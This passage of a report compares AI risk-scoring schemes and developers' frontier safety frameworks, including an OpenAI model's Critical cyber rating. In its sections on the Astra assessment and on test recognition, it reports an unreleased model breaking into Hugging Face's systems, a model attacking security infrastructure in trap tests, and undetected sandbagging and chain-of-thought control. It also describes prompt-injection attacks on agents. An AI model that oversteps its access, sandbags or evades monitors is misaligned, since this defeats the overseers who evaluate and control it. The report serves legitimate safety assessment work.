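The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and 0.97 (the default) if someone has demonstrated a working attack. OWASP suggested 0.91 for a flaw with no known exploit.

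*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments. In one threat, an attacker plants misleading content in what the agent reads before the payment authorisation is final. The signature on the payment is then valid, but it covers a purchase the user didn't intend. The CVSS base score is 8.3. Five of the ten features get 0.5, four get 1 and self-modification gets 0, for an AARS of 6.5. The average of the two scores is 7.4, and multiplying by 0.97 gives 7.178, which rounds to 7.2 and falls in the High range (7.0 to 8.9).

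Aviv and colleagues also multiplied by a mitigation factor, which is not part of OWASP's own equation in version 0.5. They set it to 1, meaning no safeguards, because they wanted to rank inherent risk. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the High band in any type of deployment. (They also checked whether eight independent raters would arrive at the same bands.)

Their scores do vary with the setting. An attack that reuses an old payment authorisation scores 6.3 with a single shopping agent, but 6.7 where several agents could reuse the authorisation at the same time.

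The averaging is harder to defend, because an agent's low autonomy can almost halve a flaw's score without making the flaw half as serious. OWASP chose to average because it considers the flaw and the agent around it equally important. But in one of its own examples, a poisoned software library gives an attacker complete control of the host computer. The CVSS score is 9.3 and the AARS is only 1.0, so the final score is 5.0, or Medium.

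### What changed in version 0.8

OWASP released version 0.8 on March 19, 2026, as Huang (2026), the project's leader, announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It was still the current version in mid-2026, according to the security vendor Spektion. The average is gone. Assessors now start from the CVSS score and add part of the gap between it and 10:

1. Subtract the CVSS base score from 10 to get the gap.
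2. Multiply the gap by the sum of the ten features divided by 10, and then by the threat multiplier.
3. Add the result to the CVSS base score.
4. Multiply the total by the mitigation factor.

The agent's features can therefore only raise a score. For the payment threat, the gap is 1.7, and 1.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 is about 1.07, which brings the total to 9.4, or Critical. This assumes that the sum of 6.5 still applies, which is only approximately true because OWASP replaced goal-driven planning with reliance on natural-language instructions and reworded other features.

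The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Partial safeguards would lower the payment threat's score to 7.8, and strong ones would lower it to 6.3, or Medium.

OWASP's worked examples changed a great deal between the versions, although the CVSS scores of these four stayed the same:

| Example | CVSS base | Sum of features, 0.5 → 0.8 | Version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
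|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of tools | 9.4 | 8.5 → 9.0 | 8.7, High | 9.9, Critical |
| Poisoned software library | 9.3 | 1.0 → 6.5 | 5.0, Medium | 9.7, Critical |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 6.0 → 7.5 | 5.7, Medium | 8.9, High |
| Gradual manipulation of goals | 2.1 | 4.0 → 6.5 | 3.0, Low | 7.1, High |

The new formula accounts for most of the change in the library example, which would score 9.4 even with the old sum of 1.0. The goal manipulation example would score only 5.2 with its old sum, so about half of its increase comes from experts grading the features differently.

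Version 0.8 corrects the worst result of averaging, but it is less useful for deciding what to fix first, because it rates seven of OWASP's ten examples Critical and the other three High. Version 0.5 spread them from Low to High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent and warns against averaging scores across findings, because the scale is ordinal and a 9.7 isn't meaningfully worse than a 9.4. The formula has the same problem, since it adds ten ordinal grades.

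The breakdown behind a score may be more useful than the score. In the goal manipulation example, the underlying flaw is minor, and most of the 7.1 comes from what the agent can do. OWASP therefore recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. Removing the agent's long-term memory and its ability to change its own goals would lower the score to 5.5.

The lender could use the method in the same way. Suppose its hidden-text flaw has a CVSS base score of 6.0. Because an officer makes every decision and the tool can't use outside tools, the features might add up to only 2, giving a score of 6.8 (Medium). If the lender later let the tool approve small loans itself and write to the loan database, the sum might rise to 3.5 and the score to 7.4 (High). But AIVSS wouldn't help with summaries that are less favourable to one ethnic group, because it starts from a security flaw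 and summaries can be biased without an attacker.

### STRIDE-AI and CORTEX

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps likelihood and impact but redefines them for attacks on AI, scoring each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. A likelihood of 1 means the attack takes significant resources and has no public tools, as with tampering with a model's internal weights. A 5 means almost anyone can do it with automated tools, as with typing malicious instructions into a chatbot. An impact of 1 is a negligible loss of quality, and a 5 is a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data or a complete bypass of the model's safety training. Products of 20 or more are rated Critical, 12 to 19 High, 6 to 11 Medium, and 5 or less Low.

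Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this scoring on a customer-service chatbot in a sandbox, using 50 hostile prompts and running each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. They scored the main threat, instructions hidden in customers' emails, at 4 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which multiply to 20. They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and marked off the emails as untrusted text. The success rate fell to 15% and the score to 2 × 5 = 10, or Medium.

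The success rates were measured, unlike the inputs to most hazard scores, but converting them into a 4 and a 2 still took judgement. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that their scoring relies heavily on the analyst. The bands also again rate rare, grave failures too low. A catastrophic attack that only a well-funded group could carry out scores 1 × 5 = 5, which is Low, even if such a group has a strong motive to try.

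Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, went in the other direction and added more factors. They drew on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to sort failures into 29 groups. To score a failure, they put likelihood and impact through a curve that reflects aversion to risk, instead of using the plain product. They then adjust the result with five modifiers:

- how sensitive the context is
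- which governance tier applies, for example under the EU's AI Act
- how exposed the model is technically, including to attacks and to gradual changes in its data
- the conditions in which people deploy it
- the residual risk

Finally, they run simulations to see how much the score could vary and how bad the unlikely extremes might be.

The modifiers sensibly allow the same failure to score differently in different deployments, since a misread date is more serious in the loan tool than in a program that sorts marketing mail. But if the lender has already graded likelihood for its own deployment, a modifier for deployment may count the same fact twice. The simulations can't correct this, because they show how uncertainty in the grades affects the final score, not whether the grades were right.

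### Where the weights come from

Some factors recur across the schemes under different names:

| Factor | FMEA | AIVSS 0.8 | STRIDE-AI | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Severity | Impact questions in CVSS | Impact | Impact |
| Likelihood | Occurrence | Ease of attack in CVSS, threat multiplier | Ease of attack | Likelihood |
| Difficulty of noticing | Detectability | Opacity | None | Traceability, within technical exposure |
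| Setting | None separately | Most of the ten features | None separately | Context, governance and deployment |
| Safeguards | New score after a fix | Mitigation factor | New score after a fix | Residual risk |

All four methods use severity and likelihood, but they don't all define likelihood the same way. In FMEA it is how often a failure happens, while in STRIDE-AI it is how easily someone could cause one. An easy attack may still be rare if nobody gains from it, so a lender that put both kinds of score in one list would be comparing different quantities.

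The schemes rely on evidence mainly for their lists of hazards and the inputs to their scores. Muhammad and colleagues built their 29 groups from recorded incidents. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz measured how often attacks succeeded. An AIVSS assessor can look up whether anyone has published or used an exploit.

The weights are mostly based on judgement. In version 0.5, OWASP weighted the flaw and the agent equally as a design principle, and counted each of the ten features equally for the same reason. The threat multiplier for a flaw with no known exploit went from a suggested 0.91 to 0.50, and it now affects only the added part of the score. OWASP calls its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. For now, safeguards that stop 90% and 99.9% of attacks could both count as strong and reduce the score by a third.

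OWASP surveyed contributors to the project in December 2025 and describes the results as an external validation signal. This overstates the survey's independence, since the contributors helped to build the scheme. They ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, while OWASP's worked example of it has the lowest score of the ten. The example describes a mild case, which may explain the difference, but then the survey provides little support for the formula.

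Estimating actual probabilities and losses would avoid doing arithmetic on ranks, but it would require more data. A lender that stays with ranks can at least check how easily the order of its list changes by moving each grade up or down a point. The hidden-text hazard's priority number then ranges from 16 to 120, and the misread date's from 24 to 120. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the lender should treat the original scores of 54 and 60 as a tie and fix the more severe hazard first.

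## Judging a model by its dangerous capabilities

The lender can list the hazards of its loan tool because it knows what the tool is for, but the developer of the language model inside the tool can't, since customers keep finding uses the developer didn't foresee. The developer can still test what the model can do before anyone outside the company gets access. If the model can't find unknown security flaws, criminals can't use it to find them, so a good test could rule out some harms even if the developer doesn't know who the users will be.

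Developers of the most capable models choose a few abilities that could contribute to very large harms and set a capability threshold for each. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the thresholds counts as an acceptable risk, because it should lack the abilities that the worst scenarios require.

Thresholds also let a company commit before it has a valuable product waiting for release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, includes plans to halt development if such abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Outsiders can check such a promise more easily if it depends on a test result rather than a general sense that the risk is too high.

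### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Assessors work backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. For example, someone with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological weapon may be able to find the general method in published papers, so a model that repeats them adds little. They are more likely to get stuck when an experiment fails and they can't tell why. A model that could diagnose the failure as well as an expert would remove that obstacle, so the threshold should be based on that ability.

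OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier at about this level, which a model reaches if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. One sign is that its advice lets a non-specialist troubleshoot successfully. The increase in a person's ability from using a model is called uplift.

Measuring uplift requires a baseline, and developers have chosen different ones. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best models of 2023 as the baseline for its novel weapons threshold. A fixed baseline avoids the drift that Ziosi and colleagues warned about, because a model can't pass just because it is only slightly more dangerous than last year's.

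Developers usually start the evaluation with automated tests, which they can easily rerun on each new version. OpenAI decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as manual probing by experts and tests by outside organisations. The most direct evidence of uplift comes from a study in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it.

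If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer adds safeguards, which Google DeepMind divides into two categories. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Deployment safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and identity checks, make it harder to misuse the model through the developer's own service. The developer needs both, because a thief with the weights could remove the refusals and run the model without monitoring.

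Developers also leave a margin by setting an alert below the threshold. Suppose experts think a model scoring 80% on a set of laboratory problems could give a novice serious help. Suppose also that the developer's models typically gain 10 points between one full assessment and the next, and that outsiders typically get 5 points more out of a model than the company's own testers do. An alert at 65% leaves room for both. If the developer waited for a score of 80%, a model might already have been able to give that help for months.

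Google DeepMind calls these early warnings alert thresholds. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the real threshold and plans a response. It may also reset the alert if it judges that the model is still far from the real threshold and the risks remain acceptable. Resetting the alert is reasonable if the test was easier than the real task, but a company in a hurry would also be tempted to do it, so a reviewer should ask why the alert was reset.

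### How OpenAI assessed Astra

OpenAI went through this sequence in public in 2026 with a model called GPT-6 Astra. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

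- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It tightened its controls although it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. It restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't meet the new requirements.

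*Path to Astra* (2026) describes further evidence that OpenAI had by September 1. Experts had tested the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a file. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to the operating system into full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and released it two days later. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers.

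The safeguards had to cover the model's own conduct as well as malicious users. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Testing for a dangerous ability can therefore cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

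The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of development and release, but it is less clear how much risk remained. In one test set, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so preventing misuse also depends heavily on filters, account monitoring and access limits. OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient, but the threshold included no numerical standard for assessing them.

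### The developers' frameworks in 2026

The three companies set their thresholds in similar areas but define them differently:

| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices make known threats; at the next tier, helps experts develop new ones | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps people with basic training make known weapons; replaces the rare experts needed for new ones |
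| Cyberattacks | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | No separate threshold |
| Manipulation | No tiers yet | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings (exploratory) | No separate threshold |
| AI research and loss of control | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects and can evade monitoring | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or automates the work of any of its AI research teams | Replaces all its research staff, or doubles the rate of AI progress |

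Google DeepMind defines its weapons and cyber levels partly by expected harm, so its assessors can't apply them using a test score alone. Anthropic's threshold for AI research also depends on more than tests. It requires the rate of progress to double, so that one year brings what would normally take two. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the usual gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times, and a doubled rate means 9 × 9 = 81 times. Anthropic would also have to find it plausible that AI was substantially responsible, which could be hard to establish before the acceleration is well under way.

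OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) said the older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. But in August the company concluded that it needed a broader approach, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

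Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. It added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harms. One covers weapons, and another covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that the company can't rule out that they could undermine human control. The company also raised its security standard for models with dangerous misuse abilities to include protection against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

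Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version of its policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with two lists, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. It also began publishing regular risk reports. Version 3.4, the current text containing these lists, took effect on July 8.

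Anthropic's reason is that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace. This argument is serious because the public faces the combined risk from all developers. But any company could use it at any threshold, which would make the thresholds ineffective. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to delay as needed if it develops a model capable of automating AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI has left open a similar exception. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a comparable one.

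### The steps in the EU's code

The voluntary EU code makes capability thresholds part of a longer procedure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that about 5 to 15 companies would have the legal duties it covers. A signatory must complete a full assessment, at a minimum before placing a model on the market, and run lighter tests at chosen points throughout the model's life.

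The developer begins by identifying systemic risks. Four of them belong in every assessment:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale or sophisticated attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to distort public opinion or an election

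The developer must also look for other systemic risks, using sources such as past incidents, near misses and information about similar models. It then writes scenarios for each risk, which make the results of later tests easier to interpret. For example, a cybersecurity score is more useful if the assessors have already described who might attack what.

For the analysis, the developer evaluates the model and gathers information that doesn't depend on it, such as expert interviews and market studies. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities they weren't looking for. The developer then models how harm could occur, estimates its probability and severity, and keeps collecting evidence after release. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies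 as safer than an earlier one or similarly safe.

The results determine the model's risk tier. Tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a developer may also include the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. This rule is sensible because it makes developers describe the next danger before they have a model that poses it. They must also estimate when they will reach that tier.

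The code requires tiers for the four specified risks, but OpenAI's public framework has none for manipulation. The company suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It may be right, since an influence campaign depends heavily on how people spread its messages. But without those tiers, the framework does not appear to satisfy the code, unless the unredacted version sent to the EU's AI Office includes them.

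The developer next explains how its tiers show that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It must include a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, abilities that the tests missed, and safeguards that people get around. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable with that margin. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding.

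Under the code, each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies might make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both follow the procedure. The AI Office can examine the justification in the Model Report, but it has no common numerical threshold to hold companies to.

### SaferAI's ratings of the frameworks

The non-profit SaferAI has scored how much these frameworks commit companies to doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion, so readers can check individual judgements.

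The overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%:

| Part of the framework | Median | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues scored whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or the company kept it, so these percentages don't measure how dangerous the companies' models are. A careful company with a short document would score badly. The large gap in governance is still informative, because a company doesn't need new science to appoint a risk officer or involve its internal auditors.

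The weak scores for identifying and analysing risks are a bigger problem for the threshold approach. Stelling and colleagues argue that a threshold should rest on a risk model (a description of the steps from a hazard to a harm) and a stated limit on how much risk the company accepts. Every company scored below 25% on defining that limit, and risk identification, which includes risk modelling, had the lowest median score of the four parts. OpenAI, for example, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident as severe harm, but doesn't give the probability of such harm at each of its published tiers, so outsiders can't work out whether the tiers are set at the right level.

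The ratings predate the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's new risk reports would probably raise its score, and dropping its unconditional promise to pause would probably lower it.

### Ability and actual harm

The most common objection to capability thresholds is that a model's abilities alone don't determine its risk. Astra had much the same ability to find security flaws before and after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, but the danger to the public was different. Defenders can also use that ability to repair flaws before criminals exploit them. A capability score doesn't account for safeguards or for who uses the model.

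Judging a model by its dangerous capabilities can also understate its risk, because a model doesn't need unusual ability to do harm. When the loan tool writes summaries that disadvantage one ethnic group, it is using a fairly ordinary skill badly. Those summaries could harm thousands of people without the model coming near a capability threshold for weapons or cyberattacks.

Defenders reply that reaching a threshold only starts a fuller assessment. In that assessment, Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. This answers the objection fairly well for models above the threshold. Below it, the company treats low ability as sufficient evidence of acceptable risk, so a threshold set too high would exempt models that need the fuller assessment. The lower Tracked Capability Levels reduce this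 problem, but only in the areas that have them.

Google DeepMind also considers marginal risk, which is low if other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Like Ziosi and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues worry about comparisons with other companies' models, and a fixed baseline for uplift doesn't remove that worry.

### Tests that become too easy

A test becomes less informative once models get nearly everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows that the model is very capable, but not how much harder a task it could manage. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the test material during training, a problem known as contamination.

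OpenAI responded by building a new test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. Fresh tasks are a good way to address both saturation and contamination, but developers have to keep making them, and few experts can write ones that are hard enough.

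Small sets of difficult tasks also leave a lot of statistical uncertainty. If a model failed all 20 tasks in such a test, its true success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. This result would therefore be only weak evidence that the model is safe, although even a few successes could be strong evidence that it is dangerous.

### Abilities that testers miss

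Testers may also miss some of what a model can do. A model might fail with a plain prompt but succeed with better tools, more computing time or many attempts. Suppose it completes an attack once in 100 tries on average. Testers who try ten times will probably see no successes, while a criminal who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one.

OpenAI accepts this point and treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on a model's ability. A low score therefore can't rule out danger by itself, and a developer that wants to use one for that purpose also needs evidence that its testers tried about as hard as an attacker would.

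Google DeepMind tries to provide this by testing models with extra tools and computing power, and it adjusts its alerts if progress speeds up. It makes an exception for AI research, where it can also use its own researchers' progress as evidence because it doesn't expect anyone to try significantly harder than it does. OpenAI took another reasonable approach with Astra in August, when it treated the model as possibly Critical until it knew more. This precaution can delay a harmless model, but a few weeks' delay seems minor when the abilities are this dangerous.

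### Models that recognise a test

Better prompts and more attempts help less if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, and gives this as one reason it can't guarantee meeting its recommendations on misaligned models.

A good result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer repeats an old test and finds that its newer models attack forbidden targets less often, but also remark more often that they are being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the models are better behaved in general or only when they suspect a test.

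OpenAI built traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests that simulated the original evaluation, and Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training, which is plausible, but Astra could also have produced this result by recognising the traps.

Tests like these concern what models tend to do, but for capability thresholds, the greater worry is that a model could deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reported that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of deception. The sandbagging result shows that OpenAI's monitors could have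 missed sandbagging in Astra's ordinary evaluations, but because testers had pushed Astra to do it, the result doesn't show that any occurred there.

The defenders' best reply is that a model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one it lacks. When Astra broke out of a protected browser, OpenAI could conclude that the model was dangerous without trusting its motives. High scores therefore remain good evidence, and the doubt is mainly about low ones. To rely on a low score, a developer needs evidence that is harder for the model to manipulate, such as its record in real work and tests of its ability to sandbag. Anthropic recommends that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers also check whether those models have manipulated the key evidence.

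## Estimating the probability and size of harm

Even reliable test results don't show how much harm a developer should expect from a model, or how much of that harm its safeguards prevent. Some assessors try to estimate both directly by listing the steps that lead to a harm and assigning a number to each.

The lender could do this for wrongful refusals. Suppose the loan tool wrongly recommends refusing 0.5% of its 40,000 applicants a year, loan officers miss 30% of those errors, and a wrongly refused applicant loses $2,000 on average, perhaps by borrowing elsewhere at a higher rate. The expected harm is:

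40,000 × 0.5% × 30% × $2,000 = $120,000 a year

The lender can compare this figure with a limit, and the tool would fail if the limit were $100,000. It can also compare the figure with other risks, such as the hidden-text fraud that costs an average of $100,000 a year. Later, the lender can check the estimate against what happened. The calculation implies 60 wrongful refusals a year, so a review of old files that found 300 would show that the lender's numbers were badly wrong. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, emphasize this last advantage. If someone predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, they have a clear reason to review their model.

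This result depends on the accuracy of the inputs, though. If the error rate were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the expected harm would fall to $24,000, while at 2% it would rise to $480,000, nearly five times the limit. A small test wouldn't determine the error rate precisely. If the lender checked 200 past applications and found one wrongful recommendation, its best estimate would be 0.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%.

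### Numerical limits on risk

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. US nuclear regulators' benchmark is that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, according to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*.

Nuclear regulators originally argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators needed probabilities to argue that such an accident was very unlikely. The first systematic study, in 1975, drew intense criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected some of its findings in 1979. But the study had also found that most of the risk came from seemingly minor events, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such events.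 An estimate can therefore help people find the sources of a risk even before its total is reliable.

The comparison with reactors has limits. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose AI system operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways nobody has listed. Their report draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Some of its authors developed methods described in this section, so it isn't a fully independent assessment of them.

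AI laws so far contain only part of a numerical limit on risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 uses the same figures as OpenAI, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and likewise sets no limit on the probability of such an event.

If a regulator set a complete limit, a developer could use it to work out how much damage its safeguards must prevent. Suppose society accepts at most $1 billion a year in extra cyber damage from a model, and ransomware attacks on small firms account for a tenth of the danger. The limit for those attacks is then $100 million a year. If the model would add $400 million a year in damage from those attacks without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent at least three-quarters of it.

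### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI's method is the most detailed attempt so far to produce such estimates for AI. SaferAI tried it on cyberattacks in a companion study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. SaferAI started from standard lists that give 560 combinations, far too many to model, and kept a few that were realistic, had happened before and seemed likely to become easier with AI. This favours familiar attacks. Murray and colleagues accept this bias for forecasts of the next 12 months because they think entirely new attacks are probably a small part of the risk over that period.

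Next, the modellers break each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate. For cyberattacks there are four main ones. With invented numbers, a ransomware scenario might look like this:

| Parameter | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $220,000 |
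| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $52.8 million |

No single parameter rises by more than 60%, but the damage is 2.6 times as high because the increases multiply.

The modellers then divide the attack into stages, such as getting into a network, running malicious code and gaining administrator rights, and estimate the chance of success at each. If every stage must succeed, the modellers multiply the probabilities. If there are two independent ways in and each works 40% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. Finer stages are easier to estimate and make it easier to see where AI helps most. But every division risks leaving out a route that an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question.

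### The baseline and a check on one reviewer

The third step is to use incident reports, crime statistics and case studies to estimate the harm that would occur without AI. A cybersecurity expert then reviews each scenario. These baseline estimates are often unreliable, and several entries in the ransomware example are marked as having weak source material.

Murray and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers by sending one expert a scenario with twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified. They raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85% and the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of collecting the victim's files from 90% to 25%. They also rewrote the supporting reasons to match. The expert objected to all three false probabilities.

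The check shows that an alert expert can spot some large errors, but it gives no reliable detection rate for this expert or for others. Murray and colleagues' conclusion that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, is therefore too strong. They had warned the expert that the scenario might contain false values, so the expert was more suspicious than usual. Two of the objections were only that the numbers seemed "a little high". Murray and colleagues don't report what the expert thought of the nine genuine estimates, some of which may have seemed a little high too. And even a reviewer who catches only 37% of such errors would catch three out of three about one time in twenty.

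### Indicators and expert estimates

In the fourth step, the modellers choose indicators of how much AI might help. SaferAI used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Uplift studies would give more direct evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new model. With benchmarks, SaferAI can also ask about models that don't exist yet. However, the benchmarks only loosely match real attacks. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, even though some of the scenarios start with a phishing email.

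The fifth step turns benchmark results into estimates of harm. The modellers ask experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves a certain task and all easier ones but usually fails at harder ones. They then ask, for example, how likely a ransomware group with this model would be to gain administrator rights. Each expert gives a three-point estimate, consisting of the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and says how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. An expert might give a range of 10% to 45% and a best guess of 25%, with 80% confidence in the range.

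SaferAI collects these answers using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts first work alone and write down their reasons. They then meet to discuss their biggest disagreements, and afterwards revise their estimates privately. The organisers combine the revised estimates. This lets the experts learn from each other's arguments without having to agree. The questions about ranges and confidence are meant to reduce overconfidence.

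Getting these estimates from experts takes a lot of work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For a single ransomware scenario, each estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI ability, then did so again after a discussion. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and asked one human expert to look for implausible answers.

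### Simulating the total

The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a value at random from each parameter's range, with more plausible values coming up more often. It multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose the lender replaces its single numbers with these estimates:

| Parameter | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
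|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful recommendations to refuse | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Errors that officers miss | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Loss per applicant | $500 | $2,000 | $8,000 |

If 800 of 10,000 rounds gave a total above $500,000, the lender would put the chance of exceeding that amount at 8%.

SaferAI calculates the mean of quantities such as damage by adding the lowest value, four times the best guess and the highest value, and dividing the total by six. If the lender treats all three parameters this way, its average harm is about $238,000, almost twice the $120,000 it got by multiplying the best guesses. The average is higher because each range extends further above the best guess than below it, and the simulation includes those bad cases.

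In each round, SaferAI takes all the values from the same expert. An expert who is pessimistic about one parameter is often pessimistic about others, so mixing their values with an optimist's would hide how much the two experts' totals differ.

### Results for nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. One was the best AI of late 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The other was a hypothetical model that could solve everything in both. At the late-2025 level, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios:

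| Attacker | Target and attack | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
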